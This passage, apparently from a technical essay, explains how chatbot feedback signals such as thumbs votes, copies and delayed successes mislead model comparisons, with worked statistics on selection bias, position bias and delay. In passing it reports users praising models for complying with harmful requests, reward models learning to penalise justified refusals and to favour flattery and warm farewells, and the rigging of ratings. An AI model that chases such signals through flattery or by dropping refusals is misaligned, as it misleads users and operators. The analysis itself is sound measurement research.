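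### How the worse model wins the vote

More traffic helps when feedback is rare, but not when the people who click differ from those who don't. Suppose model A satisfies 80% of its users and model B satisfies 70%. Dissatisfied users of either model click thumbs-down 3% of the time. Satisfied users of A click thumbs-up 1% of the time. B has a warmer manner, and its satisfied users click thumbs-up 2% of the time.

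| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80% | 70% |
| Thumbs-up rate | 0.80 × 1% = 0.8% | 0.70 × 2% = 1.4% |
| Thumbs-down rate | 0.20 × 3% = 0.6% | 0.30 × 3% = 0.9% |
| Positive share of votes | 0.8 / 1.4 = 57% | 1.4 / 2.3 = 61% |

B has a higher thumbs-up rate and a higher share of positive votes, although it leaves 50% more users dissatisfied. The result would also look reliable, because about 4,700 responses per model are enough to detect a gap this wide with 80% power.

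Writing *s* for the share of satisfied users, *a* for their chance of clicking thumbs-up and *d* for a dissatisfied user's chance of clicking thumbs-down gives

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-ups}}{\text{thumbs-downs}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{a}{d}$$

The ratio of positive to negative votes equals the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users, which is what the operator wants to know, multiplied by the ratio of their click rates. For A the product is 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, and for B it is 2.33 × 2/3 = 1.56, so B scores higher even though A satisfies more users. If dissatisfied users click at the same rate for both, B's satisfied users would have to click 71% more readily than A's for B to win on the share of positive votes, but only 14% more readily for B to win on thumbs-up rate. Differences in click rates therefore distort the share less easily.

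The thumbs-down rate ranks the models correctly here, but only because the example assumes that dissatisfied users of both models are equally likely to click thumbs-down. If B's warmth made its dissatisfied users so reluctant to complain that fewer than 2% of them clicked it, B would look better on that measure too.

The same formula shows that the share of positive votes reveals little about a single product. In March, Amazon's chatbot had 31 thumbs-ups and 181 thumbs-downs, so 15% of its votes were positive. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely to click as satisfied ones, about 34% of all users were satisfied. If they were 20 times as likely, 77% were. By coincidence, *Whom to Trust?* (Türkmen and Keleş, 2026) reports a satisfaction rate of 77.2% for the shopping assistant of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace, which asks users after each interaction whether they were satisfied.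 The gap between 15% and 77.2% may reflect a large difference in quality, or mainly a difference in how the two products collect votes.

Selective rating also complicates research on harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined chats with Claude that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among the chats that users had rated, these had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Users may well have liked them, as the researchers suggest, but the share could also be higher because satisfied users were more likely to leave a rating in these chats than in others.

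### Two readings of silence

Model A's users leave no feedback on 98.6% of responses. Some of those users gave up on the chatbot, and others had what they needed. Researchers who study web search use the term *good abandonment* for when a searcher leaves without clicking a result because the results page already contained the answer.

An operator that counts silence as failure ranks its models by thumbs-up rate, as the simple version of Thompson sampling does, while one that counts silence as success ranks them by thumbs-down rate. These two assumptions also give the lowest and highest satisfaction rates consistent with the votes, which are 0.8% and 99.4% for A and 1.4% and 99.1% for B. An operator therefore cannot tell from votes alone which model is better, and any ranking depends on an assumption about the silent users.

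In the Cider Chat study, developers who came back in the second month had mostly written neutral messages in the first, while those who stopped using the assistant had been more negative on average. The correlation was only 0.15, so this is weak evidence that neutral messages usually don't hide serious frustration. However, a third of all conversations had just one user message, so there was no later message from which to judge the user's mood.

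### When the strong model gets the hard questions

A fair vote can still mislead if the models answer different requests. Suppose that every user gives an honest verdict, and that a router sends 90% of hard requests to a strong model and 90% of easy ones to a cheap model. Out of 1,000 requests of each type, the log would show:

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 95 of 100 satisfied (95%) | 630 of 900 satisfied (70%) | 72.5% |
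| Cheap model | 810 of 900 satisfied (90%) | 50 of 100 satisfied (50%) | 86% |

The strong model is better on both types of request but looks worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A router that works well produces this pattern by itself, and an operator who reads only the last column might retire their best model.

User satisfaction varies enough between types of request to skew comparisons between models. Trendyol's users were satisfied with 77.9% of answers about products but only 64.9% of answers about sellers, where the right answer on shipping or packaging varies by seller. A model that received equal numbers of both would score about 71%, nearly six points below the assistant's average, even if it were no worse. Users' willingness to click also varies by topic. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing,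 so a model that handles many tax questions will receive few hearts.

Comparing the models separately on easy and hard requests removes the reversal if the operator can tell which requests are hard. Assigning requests to models at random removes it even if no one can tell which are hard.

### Inverse propensity weighting

When the router has already chosen which model gets which request, the operator can correct the log afterwards. *Inverse propensity weighting* gives more weight to verdicts that were unlikely to reach the log. The *propensity* $e_i$ is the probability that the log contains a user's verdict on a given model's response to request *i*. It is the chance that the router picks that model multiplied by the chance that the user then gives a verdict. The estimated satisfaction rate over all *N* requests is

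$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{o_i \, s_i}{e_i}$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the log contains such a verdict and 0 if not, and $s_i$ is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one. A verdict that had a 10% chance of being recorded counts ten times, because it stands for ten requests like it.

In the example, the strong model's 95 satisfied users with easy requests count as 95 / 0.1 = 950, and its 630 with hard requests count as 630 / 0.9 = 700. Together they make 1,650 out of 2,000, or 82.5%. The cheap model gets 810 / 0.9 + 50 / 0.1 = 1,400, or 70%. Each model would have reached these rates if it had answered all 2,000 requests.

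The method needs every propensity to be above zero. If the router never sends hard requests to the cheap model, no weight can make up for the missing verdicts, which is one reason to keep exploring. Small propensities also make the estimate noisy. If only one user in ten gave a verdict, the strong model would have about ten verdicts on easy requests, each counting 100 times, and one user changing their verdict would move that model's estimate by five percentage points.

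The more serious failure concerns the second part of the propensity, the chance that a user gives a verdict. An operator knows how its router chooses, but it has to estimate how users respond. In the earlier example, model A received 800 thumbs-ups and 600 thumbs-downs on 100,000 responses. If the operator knew that satisfied users click 1% of the time, it would calculate 800 / 0.01 = 80,000 satisfied users, the correct 80%. But it only observes that 1.4% of all users click. Dividing by that rate gives 800 / 0.014 ≈ 57,000, or 57%, the same as the share of votes that are positive.

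Adding the topic, the time of day or the user's history to the estimate helps only if satisfied and dissatisfied users who are alike in those respects are equally likely to click. We cannot confirm this from the log, let alone SLARouter's stronger assumption that every response is equally likely to receive feedback. If only 50% of A's users were satisfied, and 1.6% of them clicked thumbs-up while 1.2% of the others clicked thumbs-down, A would still receive 800 thumbs-ups and 600 thumbs-downs. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*, because whether a verdict is missing depends on what it would have been.

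### Feedback in users' own words

Follow-up messages are more common than clicks and give more detail about what went wrong. Liu and colleagues studied them in WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and in LMSYS, which comes from Chatbot Arena. They read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, or asking for clarification.

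More than half of the later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, whereas *WildFeedback* detected it in only 12.8% of WildChat conversations. The sample of 34 is small, but automatic detection probably explains part of the gap. *WildFeedback* relied on a language model, and when Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini do the labelling, it found only 36% of the feedback they had found by hand. The LMSYS conversations can't show how common feedback is, because earlier researchers had selected them for containing it. Neither count includes people who left after one response.

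The team compared prompts that led to praise, prompts that led to complaints and random prompts, using 1,000 of each from both LMSYS and WildChat. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both collections. In LMSYS they were also the lowest in quality, scoring 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for random prompts. Many came from users who were trying to get the model to do something harmful and praised it when it complied. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were slightly better than random prompts (0.33 compared with 0.31), perhaps because users were pleased to see a difficult request handled well. An operator that rewarded praise in both products would therefore encourage quite different behaviour in each.

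Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Vicuna, to favour the kind of response that LMSYS users praised over the kind they criticised. Its MTBench score didn't change, and its score on the harder WildBench fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral, another small model, improved on both benchmarks after the same training with WildChat data.

They then trained Mistral on new responses from the stronger GPT-4o-mini. Mistral got its best MTBench score, 6.3, when those responses took account of users' complaints, compared with 5.8 when GPT-4o-mini answered the same prompts without seeing the complaints. On WildBench, it scored 31.8 with the complaints, 51.7 without them, and 56.2 when trained on answers to random prompts. The team suggests that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely.

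Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the grading instead, since language models scored both benchmarks. They had models revise 1,000 responses that real users had criticised. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. A small model fixed it in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without. A judge model, which could declare a tie, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

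These percentages are uncertain because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and human checkers often disagreed with it on real conversations. They agreed with it much more on responses the researchers damaged on purpose. On those, the model chose correctly in 55% and 81% of cases, so it still missed many good corrections by the large model. The criticism of Liu and colleagues' WildBench result is therefore plausible but unproven. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also kept only the 48% of feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, for example, has not shown that the first recipe was bad.

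### Votes cast to deceive

The users who praised a model for going along with harmful requests wanted to influence the rest of their own conversation, but other people might click to change the product. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", though they describe no organised attempt to rig it. They found that their reward model for hearts gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they kept such examples and relied on a separate safety reward. Users' ordinary reactions can therefore push a model towards fewer refusals without anyone coordinating them.

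When feedback is rare, a few false ratings can noticeably change the rate. Three more thumbs-ups in March would have raised the thumbs-up rate on Amazon's chatbot by 10%. At Meta's rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, 100 false hearts per million messages would have the same effect. A supplier that wants a router to send more traffic to its own model could submit that many false ratings in either case.

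Randomly assigning users to options gives some protection against biased voters. People who click thumbs-up on everything end up spread across the options, so their votes mostly cancel out. Someone who wants one model to win has to recognise it first, perhaps by its style or by asking which model it is. Operators can also hide the model's name, count each account only once, and check whether an option's lead holds without the most active voters. These measures don't stop someone with hundreds of accounts that behave like ordinary users.

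### Asking a random sample

The operator can instead choose conversations at random and ask those users whether the answer satisfied them. This needs far fewer responses than waiting for clicks, because every reply can be used in the comparison. Detecting a difference between satisfaction rates of 80% for model A and 70% for model B with 80% power takes about 290 replies per model.

Asking users for a rating also limits how much missing answers can distort the result. In the genomic trial, users gave 96 ratings for 111 conversations. The researchers treat this 86.5% response rate as a cautious estimate, since one analysis could take several conversations. If 86.5% of the users asked about model A replied and 80% of them were satisfied, the true satisfaction rate would be between 69%, if none of the others were satisfied, and 83%, if all of them were. With clicks alone, the limits were 0.8%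 and 99.4%.

The limits for B would be 61% and 74%, so the ranges still overlap. A could be the certain winner only if more than 91% of users replied. Shoppers and borrowers will not answer as faithfully as trial participants who had agreed to answer. An operator with a reply rate of 30% still has to assume that the people who ignored the question resemble those who answered, though it can at least test this assumption by asking some of the people who didn't reply again. The choice of question matters too. *Feedback by Design* (2026) studies interfaces that help people explain what was wrong, because thumbs and short replies tend to convey little more than acceptance or rejection.

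### Filling the gaps with a model judge

A language model can grade every response, including those that users didn't rate. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and Wu, 2026), a related method from Alibaba, estimates satisfaction from a language model's internal representation of a conversation. Sun, Zhang and Wu took this approach because they found explicit feedback too sparse and implicit signals too ambiguous for A/B tests.

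A judge can replace missing votes only if it agrees with users, and at Trendyol the agreement was weak. Türkmen and Keleş compared four models' verdicts with about 150,000 user ratings. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, matched users in 75.0% of the cases it judged. Since 77.2% of all ratings were positive, a program that always answered "satisfied" would have done better. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.27. GPT-5.4 agreed much more often with the labels in SLARouter's tests, but those labels came from answer keys rather than users.

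The judges and the users also objected to different things. Of the dissatisfied users, 62% called the answer incomplete and 14% called it misleading or incorrect. The judges chose "misleading or incorrect" for between 39% and 62% of the answers they rejected. Unlike the users, they could see the earlier questions and answers that the assistant had drawn on. When that material had little to do with the question, 61% of users were still satisfied, while the judges approved of only 35% to 53% of the answers. The judges may well have been more accurate in those cases, so their ratings are a poor substitute for users' votes but possibly a better guide to answer quality.

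At Amazon, Zhao and colleagues combined user votes with scores from a language model, which rated answers on six measures, such as whether they stuck to their sources. A statistical model learned from past votes how those scores relate to satisfaction, so it could predict satisfaction for questions nobody had rated. After an update to the chatbot, satisfaction rose according to an estimate from 134 rated questions but fell according to the prediction for 3,302 questions. The researchers trust the prediction and attribute the difference to bias in who votes.

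That may be right, but the prediction is based on the same voluntary votes, so it can have the same bias. It also assumes that an update affects votes only through the six measures. A warmer tone, like model B's, would bring in more thumbs-ups without changing any of them. The comparison was between two months rather than between randomly assigned users, and the number of questions more than quadrupled from the first month to the second, so the mix of questions may have changed too. The votes also don't clearly show a rise, since the positive share fell from 17% to 15% in the full counts.

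## How position and timing distort the signal

Position and timing both affect the recorded feedback, regardless of answer quality. Even users who are happy to give feedback can react only to what they notice, so an answer's position on the screen affects how many clicks it gets. Reactions also take time to arrive, so the number of successes in the log depends on when the operator reads it.

Researchers first studied the effect of position in web search, where companies wanted to learn from clicks which results were relevant.

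### The examination model

The *examination model* assumes that users click on a result only if they look at it and then like what they see:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen} \mid \text{position}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{seen})$$

Suppose a page shows two answers. Answer A appeals to 50% of the users who see it, and answer B to 60%. A is at the top, where 90% of users see it, and B is further down, where only 50% do. A then gets clicks from 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of users, and B from 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. An operator who counted clicks would choose A, even though B appeals to a larger share of the users who see it. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who saw the answer recovers the original 50% and 60%. This correction is called inverse propensity weighting, and the propensity here is the chance that a user sees the answer.

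Collecting more clicks doesn't remove position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, trained a ranking program on simulated clicks from users who always saw the first result but had only a 10% chance of seeing the tenth. Without a correction for position, the program hardly improved with more clicks. With inverse propensity weighting, it kept improving and came close to a version trained on complete relevance ratings. When there were few clicks, the uncorrected program did better because the weights add noise.

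An operator can estimate how position affects viewing without eye tracking by swapping the top result with a lower one for a small share of users. The result hasn't changed, so any change in its click rate comes from the new position. In the example, A's click rate would fall from 45% at the top to 25% in the lower position. The ratio of 25 to 45 equals the ratio of 50% to 90%, and comparing answers requires only this ratio. Joachims and his co-authors ran such swaps for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles. They estimated that the least visible of the top 21 positions had about 12% of the first position's chance of being seen. A ranking trained on the corrected clicks then beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live test.

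### Trust in the top result

The examination model assumes that position affects only whether people look. To find out how people choose, Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005). The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more.

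Google's first result may have been better than its second, so the researchers secretly swapped the two for some students. Judges had separately rated how promising each result looked. On pages where the judges preferred the second result, whether swapped or not, students clicked only on the first result 15 times and only on the second nine times. On pages where the judges preferred the first, the counts were 34 and two. The students responded to relevance, but they also trusted whichever result appeared first. Only 11 students took part in this comparison, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

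When users trust an answer because of its position, the effect of position is harder to correct for. That trust may add more clicks to a weak answer than to a strong one, which users would have clicked anyway. If so, a single viewing rate for each position cannot be right for both answers.

Clicks also depended on the other results. When the researchers reversed the whole list, students clicked on less relevant results, with an average rank of 3.27 in the judges' ordering instead of 2.67. A click meant only that a result looked good compared with the others. Users of a chatbot that usually gives poor answers may likewise reward a mediocre answer.

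For this reason, Joachims and colleagues recommend treating clicks as comparisons between results. A user who skips one result and clicks another below it probably prefers the lower one. These inferred preferences matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, while two judges agreed 90% of the time. However, the inferred preferences always contradict the existing order, so a program that learns only from them tends to reverse the ranking.

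### Where order matters with language models

Order effects occur in language model products wherever users see more than one response. The dueling router described earlier must show two responses side by side, and coding assistants can list one suggestion above another.

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, built a free extension for the code editor VS Code that showed developers two completions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepted the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. The extension collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users in three months. Although the order was random, users chose the top completion 86% of the time.

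Tab is the easier keystroke, so the team checked whether users were pressing it by reflex. Users took a median of six seconds to choose the top completion and nine to choose the bottom one, which the team considered too long for a reflex. But users could have spent six seconds without reading both completions. Those who chose the bottom one took longer when the two were similar, presumably because they were comparing them. Those who chose the top one did not, so many of them may have read only that completion, found it good enough and pressed Tab.

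*PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised models, found a much smaller effect. Participants talked to four models in random order and then ranked them. The models in the first three positions came top 24.1%, 23.2% and 24.1% of the time, and the model in the last position came top 28.6% of the time. These participants had to rank all four models, so they had a reason to consider each one, whereas a developer in the middle of a task just wants usable code. An operator therefore can't reuse a correction from another product and has to measure the effect in its own interface.

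Users always read a regenerated answer after the original. By then they know roughly what to expect, have probably disliked the first answer, and may look only for what has changed. If the operator always sends these requests to a stronger model, it can't use the log to separate that model's quality from the effect of coming second. If it picks the model at random instead, it can compare regenerated answers with each other, but still not with first answers.

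Position matters even when there is only one response, because users have to see the button to click it. Suppose two models write equally good answers, the thumbs-up button is below each answer, and 2% of users who see the button click it. If 90% of users reach the end of the first model's short answers and 60% reach the end of the second model's long ones, the thumbs-up rates are 1.8% and 1.2%. A bandit would learn to serve the first model. Fixing the button to the edge of the screen would remove this advantage. Changing the size or position of a Copy button could alter the copy rate in the same way.

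Response time has a similar effect. Chi and colleagues found that the longer developers waited for a pair of completions, the less likely they were to accept either one. To keep the comparison fair, the extension held back the faster completion until the slower one was ready. A router that serves one response at a time can't do this without slowing down its fast model, so a slow model will lose some acceptances even if its code is better. This loss is partly justified because users care about speed, but an operator whose reward already includes a penalty for waiting time would be penalizing slow models twice.

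### Random order and swapping

Showing the options in random order gives each the same average visibility. In the first example, if each option is on top for half of the users, A gets clicks from 45% of users when it is on top and 25% when it is not, or 35% overall. B gets 54% and 30%, or 42% overall. B now leads, and the ratio of 35% to 42% is the same as that of 50% to 60%.

Randomising position makes the comparison fair, but a strong preference for one position still hides much of the difference between the models. Suppose developers accept model A's code 91% of the time when it is above model B's and 19% of the time when it is below. The top completion then wins 86% of votes, as in *Copilot Arena*, and A wins 55% overall. Without the position effect, A would win about 61%, assuming that being on top multiplies either model's odds by the same factor. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power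 takes about 780 votes, compared with about 170 for 61%.

The operator can recover part of this loss by recording which model was on top, calculating A's win rate separately for each order, and averaging the two. It then needs about 375 votes, because position explains much of the variation between votes.

The statistical model behind the *Copilot Arena* leaderboard had no term for position. According to its scores, the highest-ranked of the ten models would beat the lowest-ranked one only about 55% of the time. Random ordering keeps position from favoring any model in the ranking, but the scores probably understate the real differences between the models.

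If the judge is a language model, the operator can show it every pair twice, once in each order, because unlike a person it won't remember the first showing. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) did this with 12 judge models. In 15.0% of comparisons the judge both times chose whichever response came first, and in 4.2% it both times chose whichever came second. The order therefore decided almost a fifth of the comparisons, which an operator could treat as ties.

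Judges differ in which position they favour. The three models in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o simulated the human participants, talking to the four models and ranking them. It gave the top rank to the model in the first position in 44.9% of trials and to the model in the last position in 7.2%, whereas people slightly favoured the last position. An operator that tested its interface on simulated users would correct for a bias that its real users don't have.

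Order also matters most when the choice is difficult. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's position bias was stronger when it compared models of similar performance and could almost disappear when one was much better. Operators mostly need experiments to choose between similar models, where this bias is stronger.

### Successes that arrive late

If the operator counts every logged response without a signal as a failure, it miscounts successes whose signals haven't arrived yet. This favours options whose rewards come quickly.

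Suppose option A gives short answers that users copy soon after reading, while option B writes long reports that many users read in the evening. A succeeds 50% of the time with an average delay of one hour, and B 60% of the time with an average delay of ten hours. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which a success is equally likely to arrive in each further hour of waiting, the share of responses with a recorded success after *t* hours is

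$$p\left(1 - e^{-t/m}\right)$$

where *p* is the eventual success rate and *m* the average delay.

| Time since the response | Recorded success of A | Recorded success of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 43% | 11% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 27% |
| 18 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 50% | 55% |
| 48 hours | 50% | 60% |

For the first 18 hours, A looks better than B in the log, although B is the better option. A router that learned from the log after two hours would move nearly all its traffic to A. B's late successes could correct its estimate, but only if the system changes the old entries from failure to success. Otherwise, B's estimate stays too low permanently.

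Delayed feedback also makes new options look worse than they are. Suppose an operator launches an exact copy of B under another name and sends it a steady flow of requests. After one day, the copy has a logged success rate of 37%, because many of its responses are only a few hours old. The original, which has been running for a month, has a rate of 59%. The operator would wrongly conclude that the copy was much worse. To avoid this, the operator should compare responses of the same age.

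### Chapelle's model and waiting windows

Advertisers had this problem long before chatbots did. They pay for adverts that lead to purchases, and a purchase can follow up to a month after the advert appears. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle proposed estimating the success rate and the delay together. For each event, the model has a probability *p* of eventual success and an average delay *m*, both of which can depend on features such as the type of request. It treats the two kinds of log entry differently:

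$$\text{success after } d \text{ hours: } \; p \cdot \frac{1}{m} e^{-d/m} \qquad \text{nothing after } t \text{ hours: } \; (1 - p) + p\, e^{-t/m}$$

The second expression adds the probabilities of the two reasons for silence, that the success will never come and that it will come but hasn't yet. The program then searches for the values of *p* and *m* that make the whole log most likely.

Under this model, silence counts against an option only as far as the delay justifies. The chance that a response with no signal after *t* hours will still succeed is

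$$\frac{p\, e^{-t/m}}{1 - p + p\, e^{-t/m}}$$

After two hours, a silent response has a 12% chance of succeeding if it came from A and a 55% chance if it came from B.

The method needs a log that goes back far enough. An option with a 30% success rate and an average delay of 4.4 hours would also show 11% after two hours, as B does. The exact times of those few early successes would barely help distinguish them. After a day, that option would show 30% and B would show 55%.

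The exponential curve also fits some signals poorly, because it is highest right after the response and then falls smoothly. A next-day return can't happen on the same day, and a user who receives a report at 11 p.m. may be asleep for the next eight hours. According to *Display advertising* (2017), delays in advertising range from a few milliseconds to months, so one average delay may not describe even a single product well.

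A simpler solution is a *waiting window*. The operator leaves each response unlabelled for a fixed time, such as 24 hours, and then records whether a success has arrived. A 24-hour window ranks A and B correctly, at 50% and 55%, while any window shorter than about 18 hours ranks them in the wrong order. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes the drawback in advertising, where waiting longer makes the labels more accurate but the data less fresh. With a 24-hour window, a router would serve a faulty new model for a full day before it had any labels for that model.

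To use fresh data, some advertising systems record a failure immediately and add a second entry, marked as a success, if one arrives later. For 100 responses from B, the finished log contains 100 failures and 60 successes, so the apparent success rate is 60 / 160 = 37.5%. The operator can undo this distortion. If *q* is the apparent rate, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{q}{1 - q}$$

which gives 0.375 / 0.625 = 60%. This correction is one of five training methods, along with Chapelle's, that *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) compared. It is exact only once the late successes have come in, so a recently launched option still looks too weak.

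### Bandits that have to wait

Delay alone does limited damage to a bandit algorithm. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) explains that when each option's rewards follow a fixed pattern, delay adds regret that depends on how many outcomes are outstanding at once, but not on the total number of requests. A service with 1,000 requests an hour and a signal that takes a day has about 24,000 outcomes outstanding. The router makes worse choices while it waits for them, but this initial loss hardly matters over many millions of requests.

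Mathematicians know less about routers that also use the content of the request. Under early guarantees for linear bandits, the family that includes LinUCB, regret could grow with the total delay, which rises with every request. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) investigates when linear bandits can do as well as simpler algorithms, and distinguishes delays that depend on the outcome from delays that don't.

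Chatbot users may complain about a bad answer at once but give thanks for a good one only at the end of the chat, if at all. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) studies this kind of delay. In one of its examples, an option succeeds half the time, but its failures are reported immediately and its successes are never reported. The average of the reports received is therefore zero, however long the operator waits.

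Han's algorithm fills each gap with a success until a report arrives. The estimate for an option that has served *m* requests and received *n* reports, with rewards adding up to *G*, is

$$\frac{G + (m - n)}{m}$$

plus an allowance for uncertainty. An option's estimate therefore falls only when failures come in. The algorithm divides requests evenly among the options whose estimates are close to the best, so that it waits for feedback on all of them at the same time instead of one after another. Han proves that this works even if the best option never produces any reports, provided that enough of the worse options' failures do arrive.

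This condition is hard to meet with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, since most dissatisfied users click nothing. Han also proves that no algorithm can learn reliably once the worse option's missing share is as large as the gap between the options. For example, if two options differ by 12.5 percentage points and one outcome in eight never arrives, the missing outcomes could be successes for one option and failures for the other, or the reverse. The log would look the same either way. Thumbs clicks are missing far more often than one time in eight. The guarantees suit a signal like next-day return much better, because the operator knows by the end of the following day whether each user came back.

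### Which turn gets the credit

Suppose a borrower asks about the interest on a four-year loan of $12,000 at 7% but doesn't say how they will repay it. The router picks the cheap model, which asks whether the borrower will make monthly payments or repay everything at the end. The borrower answers "monthly", and the router picks the expensive model, which calculates the interest as $1,793. The borrower clicks thumbs-up.

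If the log credits only the response that was clicked, it records a success for the expensive model and a failure for the cheap one. But the cheap model's question was necessary, because $3,360 would have been correct if the loan had simple interest and a single repayment at the end. A router trained on this log would favor options that guess instead of asking.

The operator could share the credit among the responses. One common rule gives a response that came *k* turns before the click a reward of $\gamma^k$, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. The operator has to choose *γ* and can't work out the right value from the log. With *γ* = 0.5, the clarifying question would get half as much reward as the final answer. With *γ* = 1, all responses would get the same reward, so a model that asked three pointless questions before an easy answer would get three extra rewards.

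A randomized experiment avoids the need for such a rule. The operator can randomly assign each conversation to one option and score it once. This is simple, but with five responses per conversation it yields only a fifth as many observations, and it doesn't show whether two models would work well together. The operator can instead pick the model at random for a single turn and compare how the conversations end. The difference then includes everything that followed from that choice, such as a better final answer after the model asked a good question.

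Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that a choice affects only its own reward, but in a conversation, one response influences the next. Nie and colleagues found this while trying to reduce the number of emojis that Meta's characters used. They removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so adding them could not raise the score. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, and they concluded that the model was imitating the style of earlier turns. If a router serves a chatty model first, the next model may therefore write chattier text too.

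Users and models may also influence each other's tone. In *PRISM-X*, an automatic grader scored each message for flattery and excessive agreement on a scale from 1 to 10. When a user's message scored one point higher, the model's next response scored 0.15 points higher on average, after accounting for the model's own previous score. When the model's response scored one point higher, the user's next message scored 0.06 points higher. These are small correlations, but they suggest that a thumbs-up late in a chat partly reflects a mood that earlier responses helped to create.

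### Four biases in Meta's user-signal models

Nie and colleagues ran into these problems when they trained reward models to predict how users would react to Meta's AI characters. They describe four biases that made it unsafe to optimise the predictions directly, but don't report how large each one was.

Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reacted to the concrete answer that followed. The reward model for thumbs-ups therefore learned to score long answers higher than clarifying questions. This is the same mistake as in the loan example, but here it affects how a model writes as well as which model the router picks.

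Many thumbs-ups come during a friendly goodbye. The data doesn't show whether each click was for the farewell or for the whole conversation, so the reward model learned to score farewells highly. The team compares this with the flattery that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could easily make good predictions without judging the response. If 90% of votes on images and 50% of votes on role-play are positive, and the two tasks receive equally many votes, a model that recognises only the task can predict 70% of votes correctly. However, it gives every response to the same request the same score.

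Finally, the reward models relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns. A user who has just said "this is brilliant" is likely to approve of the next response too, so the model can predict the reaction largely from the user's message, without using the response. A router would make the equivalent error if it credited whichever option happened to take over a conversation that was already going well.

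The team tried five signals and kept two, thumbs-ups and continued conversation. In a small study, the reward models for these two mostly agreed with the one trained on annotators' preferences. Because of the four biases and the failure of version 12 of the characters, Meta used these two models only to help rank candidate responses. The team also kept new versions' win rates below 70%, where the win rate is how often a reward model scores the new version's response above the old one's.

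Ranking responses to the same message deals with two of the biases, because all the candidates share the same task and earlier conversation. The task may still have some effect, since the published procedure discards a message if even its best response scores below a threshold, and tasks with generally higher scores could therefore supply more of the training data. The preferences for long answers over questions and for warm farewells remain, because candidates for the same message can differ in both. For these, Meta relies on the annotators' scores to outweigh the predicted clicks.

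## What copying, accepting and keeping text show

Copying looks like stronger evidence than a thumbs-up, because the user has decided to do something with the answer. The *copy rate* is the share of responses from which the user copies text. Makers of coding assistants rely on a similar measure, the *acceptance rate*, which is the share of suggestions that developers insert into their code. They have published much more about it than chatbot companies have about copying.

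### What a copy event records

A chat product can log presses of a Copy button under the whole response, presses of a button on a single code block, or keyboard copies of selected text. The copy rate for the same behaviour depends on which of these the operator logs and what it divides the count by.

GitHub counts each code block in a Copilot response as a separate generation and each press of a Copy button as one acceptance. Suppose a response contains four commands and the developer needs two of them. If all four are in one block, the developer presses Copy once, giving one acceptance for one generation. If each command has its own block, the developer presses Copy twice, giving two acceptances for four generations. Splitting the same commands into separate blocks therefore doubles the copies per response and halves the acceptances per block.

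GitHub's older interface for Copilot metrics, described in *REST API endpoints for Copilot metrics*, gave customers separate counts of copies from the chat window and insertions into a file. GitHub closed it in April 2026, and its replacement combines the two in one acceptance count. An insertion is more informative than a copy, because copied text could go anywhere, while inserted code goes to a known place where the operator can see what happens to it.

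Users copy or accept text before they have tried it. If a developer copies a function, runs it and gets an error, the copy stays in the log. A copy therefore shows only that the user intended to use the text, and an acceptance may show even less. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The RealHumanEval* that programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it with syntax highlighting, then delete it or check it later.

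### Why copy rates differ by task

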